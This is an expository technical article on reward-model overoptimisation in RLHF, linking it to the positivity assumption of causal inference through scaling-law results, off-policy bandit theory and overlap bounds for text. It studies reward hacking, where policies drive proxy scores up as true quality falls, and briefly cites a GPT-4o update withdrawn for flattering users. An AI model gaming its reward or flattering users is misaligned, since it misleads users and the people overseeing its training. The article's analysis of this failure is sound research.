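# Positivity failure in preference data and reward-model overoptimisation

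## How reward models are trained and then overoptimised

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust a language model until its responses score well. The score only approximates human judgement, and in many experiments, training the language model towards ever higher scores improves its responses for a while and then makes them worse even as the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

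### From human choices to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT as the standard one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired contractors. They then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Theoretical work usually assumes a simpler design, in which the labeller chooses between two responses to each prompt.

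To turn choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r̂ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

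loss(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))]

where y_w is the response the labeller chose, y_l is the one the labeller rejected, and E is the average over the dataset. In practice r̂ is itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

The loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so both reward functions fit the data equally well. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The ambiguity does no harm in training, because the language model only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. It matters more that the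 loss has no term for the difference between a response labellers saw and one they did not, so the reward r̂ gives an unseen response depends on how the network generalises.

### Optimising against the score

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model fine-tuned on human-written answers. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them with r̂ and shifts probability towards those that score well. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise

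E[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from π and β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π_ref. If there are only two possible responses and π_ref gives each a probability of one half, a policy that gives the first 90% and the second 10% has a divergence of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always gives the first response has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If π_ref had given that response a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would be ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, and if π_ref had given it no chance at all, the divergence would be infinite. A finite KL therefore confines π to responses that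 π_ref could have produced, but some of those may be very rare under π_ref.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. But Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

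Best-of-N sampling, a cruder way to optimise, draws N responses from π_ref, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy. Stiennon and colleagues give this policy's divergence from π_ref as log N − (N−1)/N, or about 0.2 nats for N = 2 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### Three distributions of responses

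The comparisons in a preference dataset are normally logged, meaning that labellers made them before the optimised policy existed. Nobody asked them about the responses that policy would go on to write. Later arguments turn on keeping three distributions apart:

- μ, the behaviour distribution, is where the responses in the labelled comparisons came from.
- π_ref is the language model before optimisation against the reward model.
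- π is the policy, or the selection rule, after optimisation.

In real projects, the distribution of labelled responses, μ, seldom matches the reference policy, π_ref. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from several generations of their models, from best-of-N selection and from the original posters. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised models, but some came from policies already trained with PPO. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected almost all their comparisons from models with 52 billion parameters, then used the resulting reward models to train much smaller policies as well. The small policies' responses tended to differ from the labelled data even before optimisation began, though the policies still improved. The KL penalty does not reflect this mismatch because it measures only distance from π_ref.

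Developers can also collect more labels after optimising a policy. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their optimised policies, retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset and repeated the process. In a controlled test, one policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of their original models' responses. Another learned from an equally large set, of which a third was original data and the rest came from best-of-N selection and optimised policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the two sets were the same size, the gain came from changing μ.

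### The overoptimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen overoptimisation with human judges. They optimised policies against one reward model to different degrees and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but harder optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

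Human labels cost too much to trace such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true reward r*, which nobody can observe at will in ordinary RLHF. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

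The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls how the gain rises and β how it declines (this β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL penalty). Both constants depend on the method and on the reward model. The best-of-N formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They did not find a satisfactory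 formula for the proxy score, and they doubt that the reinforcement-learning formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

One of their sample prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

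Larger reward models did better. Both best-of-N constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α could stay fixed while β shrank as the models grew. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and a milder decline. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

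Other results were less expected. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach a given score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty had no advantage over stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

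The experiment uses a gold model in place of people, so it can't capture any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, which may make their errors more alike than those of a proxy and a person.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise, even though they fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

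Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their datasets contain 600 to 300,000 comparisons between responses from π_ref. The highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M. The evidence for it over plain log M is weaker, because the two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy and the square root fits clearly better only for the larger ones. Under either form, adding data raises the score slowly. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by about 40%. Aouad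 and colleagues enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result does not show what more comparisons per prompt would do.

The rise and fall is one of several possible patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of inference-time methods such as best-of-N. Depending on conditions, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable", which looks too strong given these cases. The damage depends largely on whether the proxy's errors fall on the responses that optimisation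 favours.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true reward mainly to responses drifting out of the reward model's training distribution. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy reward were instead the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, optimisation would partly select responses whose noise happened to raise their score. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. The drift explanation was an interpretation, because they measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point but not how far its responses had moved from the labelled comparisons.

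In *Lecture 9* of a course on the same subject, Lambert instead treats overoptimisation as a problem of measurement, not generalisation. The policy does improve at what the reward model scores, but the score is the wrong target. One of the lecture's examples is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it flattered users. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up ratings, and if those ratings favour flattery, collecting more of them would not have helped.

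If the first reading is right, the reward model's errors should be concentrated on responses unlike any that labellers compared, and adding comparisons of such responses should correct them. If the second is right, true reward could fall even where the data are dense. The positivity assumption in causal inference is a precise form of the first idea. It requires that every action of interest had some chance of appearing in the data. Should we then expect true reward to fall when a policy chooses actions the data do not cover?

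## What the positivity assumption says

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that uses records of what people did to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. It relies on the positivity assumption, which is that people had some chance of taking each action being studied in every situation being studied. If they had no chance of taking an action in some situation, we can't determine from the records alone what effect it would have had there.

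### Potential outcomes and the place of positivity

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with these results:

| | Treatment 1 succeeded | Treatment 0 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

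Treatment 1 did better for small stones and for large stones, but worse overall. This happened because doctors gave it mostly to patients with large stones, who do worse under either treatment.

To define a fair comparison, statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if the patient has treatment 1, and Y(0) is the result if the patient has treatment 0. Nobody observes both for the same patient. X is the patient's context (here, stone size), A is the action the doctor took, and Y is the recorded result. The propensity e(x,a) is the probability that a patient in context x receives action a. In this study, the propensity of treatment 1 was about 24% for small stones and 77% for large ones.

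Three assumptions connect the records to the potential outcomes:

- Consistency: the recorded result is the potential outcome of the action the doctor took, so Y = Y(A). This fails if one name covers several different actions. Ding's example is a reduction in body mass index, which could come from diet, exercise or surgery.
- Unconfoundedness: among patients in the same context, the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. This fails if doctors also went by something that affects recovery and that nobody recorded.
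- Positivity: e(x,a) > 0 for every context that occurs and every action of interest.

The average potential outcome in each context then follows in two steps:

E[Y(a) | X=x] = E[Y(a) | X=x, A=a] (by unconfoundedness)

E[Y(a) | X=x, A=a] = E[Y | X=x, A=a] (by consistency)

The final expression is the average recorded result among patients in context x who received action a. It equals E[Y·1(A=a) | X=x] / e(x,a), where 1(A=a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 for everyone else. If e(x,a) is zero, this is zero divided by zero, so the expression is undefined and the argument fails.

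In the kidney-stone study, some patients with each stone size received each treatment, so we can adjust for stone size. About 51% of the patients had small stones. Weighting each treatment's success rates for small and large stones by the share of all patients with that stone size gives 83% for treatment 1 and 78% for treatment 0, which reverses the crude comparison. We can interpret this difference as the effect of treatment if doctors used nothing else that affects recovery to choose treatments.

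Now suppose that no patient with large stones had received treatment 0. Its success rate in that group could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall rate could be anything from 44% to 93%. Treatment 1's rate of 83% falls inside that range, so we could not tell from the data which treatment was better. A study a thousand times larger would leave the same range. Positivity failure therefore doesn't imply that an untried action is bad, or that a particular estimate of it is too high. Either conclusion needs a further argument about how the estimate was made.

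Sometimes the missing outcome may not exist. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review of causal methods for anthropologists, gives the example of people born without a uterus, for whom the effect of a hysterectomy is undefined. With preference data, a labeller could judge any response to a prompt, so an unsampled response still has a true reward, which developers could find out by asking. Positivity is more doubtful here than unconfoundedness, which is less of a worry than in medicine because developers usually sample responses from a model given only the prompt.

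### From a non-zero chance to a usable estimate

A non-zero propensity is enough for the data to determine an effect in principle, but a useful estimate requires more. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the assumption for a study with two treatments. Population overlap requires 0 < e(X) < 1, where e(X) is the propensity of treatment 1. Strict overlap requires η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η > 0, so neither treatment's propensity can come arbitrarily close to zero.

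The difference shows up in the variance of the estimate. Let τ(X) be the average effect of treatment 1 over treatment 0 in context X, and τ the average effect over everyone. In large samples, no well-behaved estimator that leaves the shape of the outcome function open can have a variance below

(1/n) · E[ var(Y(1)|X)/e(X) + var(Y(0)|X)/(1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ]

Statisticians call this the semiparametric efficiency bound. The propensities appear in the denominators because they determine how many results go into each average. Of n patients in a context, about n·e receive the treatment, so the average of their results has a variance of about σ²/(n·e), where σ² is the variance of a single result. The variance is proportional to 1/e, and the standard error to 1/√e.

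Take 1,000 patients with large stones, and suppose that treatment 0 really succeeds in 69% of them:

| Propensity of treatment 0 | Patients expected to receive it | Standard error of its estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 15 percentage points |
| 0 | 0 | none, because there is no estimate |

With a propensity of 0.01, matching the precision of the first row would take 50,000 patients. With a propensity of 0, no number of patients would be enough. The second row shows thin support, and the third shows absent support.

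Population overlap can hold even when the bound is infinite. Suppose patients' propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Practically nobody has a propensity of exactly zero, but the average of 1/e is infinite. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) describes the consequences, citing a result that Khan and Tamer proved in 2010. The data still determine the average effect, but weighted estimates of it can converge more slowly than usual and have a very large or even infinite variance. Without strict overlap, nobody can guarantee the usual rate, at which quadrupling the data halves the error.

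Both conditions concern probabilities, so a sample can lack treated or untreated patients in some context even when the conditions hold. If the propensity is 0.01 and the sample has 100 patients in that context, there is a 37% chance that none of them receives the treatment. Zivich and colleagues (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic positivity, which concerns the true propensities, from stochastic positivity, which concerns the sample. A deterministic failure means that the data cannot identify the effect. A stochastic failure is an estimation problem that depends on the sample size and on how finely the analyst divides the contexts. Ding encounters a stochastic failure in survey data on school meals and children's weight. When the children were split into 80 groups by estimated propensity, some groups had only one child on one side of the comparison, so the standard error was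 undefined. It could still be computed with 50 groups.

Recording more about each patient makes unconfoundedness more plausible, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which weakens overlap by pushing some propensities closer to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap becomes more restrictive as the number of recorded variables grows, and this problem is acute for text. They also point out that analysts can manage with less overlap if they assume something about how outcomes vary. For example, a researcher who believes that treatment 1 has the same advantage for all stone sizes can estimate that advantage from small stones alone, but the estimate depends on that belief being correct.

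### Two ways to learn from logged decisions

The same problem arises when a system logs its own decisions. A news site shows a visitor (the context x) an article (the action a) and records whether the visitor clicked (the reward). It has no record of how the visitor would have responded to the other articles. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. The rule that chose the articles is called the behaviour policy or logging policy. Its probability of choosing a in context x, written μ(a|x), is the propensity e(x,a) in different notation. In preference data, the prompt is the context and the response is the action.

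The aim is to use the log to find a better policy. The value of a policy π is the average reward it would earn:

V(π) = E[ Σ_a π(a|x) · r*(x,a) ]

where r*(x,a) is the true average reward of action a in context x. To evaluate π, the log only has to cover what π would do. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, accordingly say that μ has full support for π if μ(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. The same log can be adequate for a policy close to μ and useless for one that behaves differently.

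One way to estimate V(π) is inverse propensity weighting. It averages the logged rewards, giving more weight to actions that π would choose more often than μ did:

V̂_IPW(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [π(a_i|x_i) / μ(a_i|x_i)] · r_i

With full support and known propensities, this estimate is correct on average whatever the rewards are. But if μ shows an article 1% of the time and π would show it 50% of the time, every logged showing counts 50 times, and the estimate depends on a handful of records. Ding's school-meal data show this instability. The plain weighted estimate of the effect on body mass index was −1.5, with a standard error of 0.5, while a version that rescales the weights to average 1 gave −0.16, with a standard error of 0.26. Forcing every estimated propensity to lie between 0.1 and 0.9 changed the plain estimate to −0.7.

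If μ never takes an action, the log contains no record to weight, and the action drops out of the sum. The effect is the same as giving it a reward of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the resulting error is exactly

E[V̂_IPW(π)] − V(π) = −E[ Σ π(a|x) · r*(x,a) ], summed over the unsupported actions

An unsupported action therefore looks better than it is if its true reward is negative, and worse if that reward is positive. The direction of the error depends on where someone set the zero of the reward scale.

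The other basic approach is what Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, named the direct method. It fits a model r̂ of the reward to the log and uses the model's predictions as if they were rewards:

V̂_DM(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) · r̂(x_i,a)

This formula contains no propensity, so no weight can become arbitrarily large, and the model returns a value for every action, including those that μ never took. Positivity still matters because without it the log does not determine r* for the missing actions, so the model's values for them depend on its functional form.

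For example, if we delete the cell for treatment 0 and large stones from the kidney-stone table, we can fit a model that assumes the two treatments differ by the same amount for every stone size. The model predicts a success rate of 67% for the missing cell, close to the real rate of 69%. The prediction is good because treatment 1's advantage happens to be similar for small and large stones. If the advantage had been 6 points for small stones and 40 for large ones, the three remaining cells could have been the same, and the model would still have predicted 67%.

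Dudík, Langford and Li combined the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the reward model's predictions and corrects them with the model's weighted errors on the logged data. If the log has full support, the estimator is unbiased when either the propensities or the reward model is right. An unsupported action has no logged errors, so the estimator uses the model's prediction uncorrected.

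RLHF with a reward model is a direct method, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it similarly, as reward estimation followed by policy learning. It learns from comparisons instead of individual rewards, but the structure is the same. The optimiser receives a score r̂(x,y) for any response y the policy writes, and the score doesn't show whether labellers compared many similar responses or none. Best-of-N sampling is an even closer match. Sachdeva and colleagues describe the direct method as choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, and best-of-N does this among N candidates.

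### Uniform overlap

Learning a policy is harder than evaluating one because the learner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. A single bad estimate can therefore make it choose the wrong policy. To prevent this, the usual theorems require the log to cover every candidate. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, call this condition uniform overlap. It means that for every policy in the class, the propensity of the actions the policy would choose must stay above a fixed floor. The paper lists well-known results by Kitagawa and Tetenov, by Athey and Wager, and by Zhou and colleagues that rely on this condition.

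If the class of policies allows any action in any context, uniform overlap requires μ to take every action in every context with at least some minimum probability. Propensities in a context add up to 1, so with K actions this minimum cannot exceed 1/K. That may be tolerable with ten actions, but with a million, at least one action has a propensity of one in a million or less, and the variance of its estimated reward is at least a million times the variance of a single observation, divided by n. Practical systems also avoid actions that look expensive or bad, and systems that learn as they go explore less over time.

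Theorists know that the condition is demanding. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) still assumes that every treatment has probability at least η in every context, but it names small η as a primary source of high variance. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls uniform overlap "commonly violated for rich policy classes in practice". Jin and colleagues prove that uniform overlap is sufficient but not necessary, because a more cautious learner can work with less overlap.

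*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) simulates a bandit with K actions and yes-or-no rewards to test the effect of lowering the propensity floor. The behaviour policy mixed a sharply peaked rule with a share ε of random choice, so every action had a propensity of at least ε/K. Lowering ε made every method worse, including the direct method, which never divides by a propensity.

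### When the logging policy lacks support

Sachdeva and colleagues studied what happens when some propensities are exactly zero. They define the support divergence of a policy as the probability that it takes an action μ would never take, averaged over contexts. Their main theorem concerns a learner that picks the policy with the highest inverse-propensity-weighted value. For any logging policy and any class of policies that includes it, there are rewards under which this learner can fall short of the best policy by at least

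(r_max − r_min) × (the largest support divergence in the class)

even with infinite data. Because the shortfall comes from bias, clipping large weights or otherwise reducing the variance does not cure it.

They illustrate the danger with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy takes only supported actions and has a value of −0.1. A bad policy has a value of −0.7 and takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1. Weighting counts those actions as 0, so the bad policy also appears to be worth −0.1, and the learner may choose it. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is better, but it raises the true values to 0.9 and 0.3. The unsupported actions now have a reward of 0, so both estimates are correct and the learner chooses the good policy. On this scale, however, the learner can make the opposite error, because it would never discover an excellent action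 that μ had not tried.

The researchers compare several remedies. One forbids unsupported actions altogether. Another fills in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible reward, which they call conservative extrapolation, or with a regression model's predictions, as the doubly robust estimator also does. Their preferred remedy, policy restriction, allows every action but limits how much probability a policy may place on unsupported ones.

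Policy restriction requires an estimate of the support divergence, which can be calculated from the weights π/μ. In expectation, these weights average 1 if π stays within the support of μ, and 0.7 if π places 30% of its probability outside it. The formal guarantee for this estimate is loose. When the smallest non-zero propensity is 0.01, it takes about 7 million records to guarantee an error below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. In tests, however, the estimate did converge as the log grew.

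Sachdeva and colleagues then tested the remedies on two datasets. The first, CIFAR10, is a collection of small images in ten classes. Each action was a guess at an image's class, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The logging policy was a neural network that they trained for only two passes over the data, and it guessed correctly 57.43% of the time. They made the policy progressively more concentrated on its most probable guesses and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. The second dataset contained records of credit-card transactions, with 20 features used as the context and the other 8 as the rewards of 8 actions. Each result is an average over five runs.

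Plain inverse propensity weighting performed worse on both datasets as the share of unsupported actions grew, and shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 made it much worse. Forbidding unsupported actions also worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. The regression-based methods did well, usually better than conservative extrapolation. On the credit-card data, the regression model ranked actions better than it predicted their rewards, which helped the pure direct method because it needs only the ranking.

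The direct method's success depended on a good regression model. When the researchers gave the model fewer of the input features, the direct method, regression extrapolation and the doubly robust estimator all became substantially less accurate. Policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no reward model. Policy restriction also continued to perform well when the researchers shifted the rewards.

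With policy restriction, the loss from missing support was modest. The limit on unsupported actions has to be tuned. When it was tuned using all the correct labels, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 88.4% with 43% of the actions unsupported and 85.2% with 81% unsupported. Tuning it under worst-case assumptions about the unsupported actions gave 83.5% in the 81% case. On the credit-card data, the average reward under the best tuning fell only from 0.793 to 0.774, even with 80% of the actions unsupported. A half-competent logging policy mostly avoids bad actions, so the actions missing from the log were probably ones that a good policy would seldom need. The catastrophic cases in the theorem require both missing support and a learner that assigns high value to missing actions that are bad, or no value to missing actions that are good.

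None of these remedies supplies the missing information. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that when a policy relies on many unsupported actions, logged data alone generally cannot remove the bias unless a model has learned the rewards of all actions correctly. They propose trying the unsupported actions and recording the results, and using the log for the rest. Anthropic's practice of collecting new comparisons from its optimised policies follows the same logic.

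The RLHF counterpart of policy restriction is the KL penalty, though it penalises divergence from π_ref rather than from μ. In the experiments, the same ten guesses recur across thousands of images, so a regression model can learn about a guess missing for one image from other images where the logging policy made it. Preference data lack this advantage because a chatbot's answer of several hundred words will rarely appear twice in a dataset, even for the same prompt.

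## What overlap means when the action is a text

Long answers rarely recur word for word, so we have to decide when two responses count as the same action before we can ask whether a preference dataset covers what a policy will write. If only identical texts count, the dataset covers almost nothing the policy writes. Any looser standard depends on a view about which features of a text matter to people.

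### Preference data as treatments and outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a preference dataset as data from a study in which the labellers are the patients. The treatment is what a labeller sees: a prompt x with two responses, y and y′. The outcome L is 1 if the labeller chooses y and 0 if the labeller chooses y′. The propensity is the probability of showing that prompt with that pair. Each labeller has a potential outcome L(x;y,y′) for every possible prompt and pair, and most of these are unobserved. The prompt belongs to the treatment because the labeller sees it, whereas in a contextual bandit the prompt is the context.

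The three assumptions of causal inference then become:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the labeller would make when shown that prompt and pair.
- Unconfoundedness: labellers' potential choices are independent of the prompt and pair they received. This can fail if labellers write their own prompts, because people who ask different questions may also want different answers.
- Positivity: for every prompt and every pair of responses, the probability of showing them is above 0 and below 1.

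Under these assumptions,

E[L(x;y,y′)] = E[L | X=x, Y=y, Y′=y′]

The right-hand side is the share of labellers who chose y among those who saw the pair. If we call it p, the Bradley-Terry model turns it into a difference in reward:

r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′) = log(p/(1 − p))

The data therefore determine the difference in reward between two responses, but the estimate is less precise when one response is almost always preferred. Mistaking a preference share of 50% for 51% changes the estimated difference by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

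Positivity over pairs is a strong requirement. If μ produces each of two responses 1% of the time and draws the pair independently, they appear together, in a given order, once in 10,000 draws. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers don't have to compare every pair, because reward gaps add up. If they compared A with B and B with C, adding those two gaps gives the gap between A and C, even if nobody compared them directly.

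If no chain of comparisons links two responses, the data don't determine the difference between their rewards. Suppose that for one prompt, labellers compared only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D changes neither the difference between A and B nor the difference between C and D, so the loss stays the same. But it could reverse the ranking of A and C, which matters because a policy has to assign probabilities to both.

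Most preference datasets have very few chains of comparisons linking different responses. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from competing language models. The Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset uses each response in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is roughly a million, but the dataset has only 50,000. Rankings like those in the InstructGPT project link four to nine responses to the same prompt with one another, but not with responses to other prompts.

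If each response's score were a separate parameter, a pair with a single label would get an infinite gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Reward models avoid this because they compute every score from the text with one set of weights, so a comparison of two responses also affects the scores of others.

### Why whole texts are the wrong unit

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and any dataset contains at most a tiny fraction of them. If covering a response means having labels for that exact text, coverage fails almost from the first response a policy generates, even before any optimisation.

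That standard is too strict, since reward models do predict choices between responses they have never seen. Sun and colleagues explain this by treating reward modelling as regression. Statisticians have long predicted a new sports team's strength from features such as its line-up, and in 1973 Springall added such features to the Bradley-Terry model. For text, the features are an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding, a neural network's estimates of reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

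The theorem bounds an average error over comparisons like those in the dataset, so it doesn't bound the error on responses elsewhere in the embedding space. The bound also shrinks very slowly with more data when the embedding has many dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions and s measures smoothness. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, a thousand times more data would lower it by about 1.4%. Reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because people's choices depend on far fewer features than an embedding contains.

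The opposite standard, which requires only that μ give a text positive probability, is too lax. A language model's softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every text has positive probability unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. If a language model wrote the labelled responses without such a cutoff, no amount of optimisation can take π outside the support of μ.

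It is true but uninformative that μ formally supports every response, since that includes both a sensible answer and a page of gibberish. If support instead means that the exact response has been labelled, μ covers neither. A sensible answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−30, so even the most ordinary answers will not recur. A useful notion of overlap has to separate the sensible answer from the gibberish. One way is to measure how much more likely a response is under π than under μ, which leads to strict overlap. Another is to count responses as the same action when they share the features that people judge.

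### Strict overlap in long texts

The results that D'Amour and colleagues proved for patients with many recorded variables carry over to text. For a given prompt, mix equal numbers of labelled responses, drawn from μ, and responses from the optimised policy π. Let e(y) be the probability that a response y from this mixture came from π. The tokens of the response play the part of the patient's variables. Then

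e(y) = π(y|x) / (π(y|x) + μ(y|x))

Keeping e(y) between η and 1 − η, as strict overlap requires, is the same as keeping the density ratio π/μ between η/(1 − η) and (1 − η)/η. D'Amour and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart the two distributions can be:

KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ (1 − 2η) · |log(η/(1 − η))|

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under π, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest allowed ratio. The factor (1 − 2η) appears because probabilities sum to 1. If π makes some responses more likely than μ does, it must make others less likely, and these lower the average.

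| η | Largest density ratio allowed | Largest KL divergence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.8 nats |
| 0.01 | 99 | 4.5 nats |
| 0.00005 | about 20,000 | 9.9 nats |

A policy 10 nats from μ must produce some responses at least 22,000 times as often as μ does, so η must be below roughly 0.00005. If the labelled responses came from π_ref, best-of-1,000 sampling, at 5.9 nats, exceeds the 4.6 nats that η = 0.01 allows.

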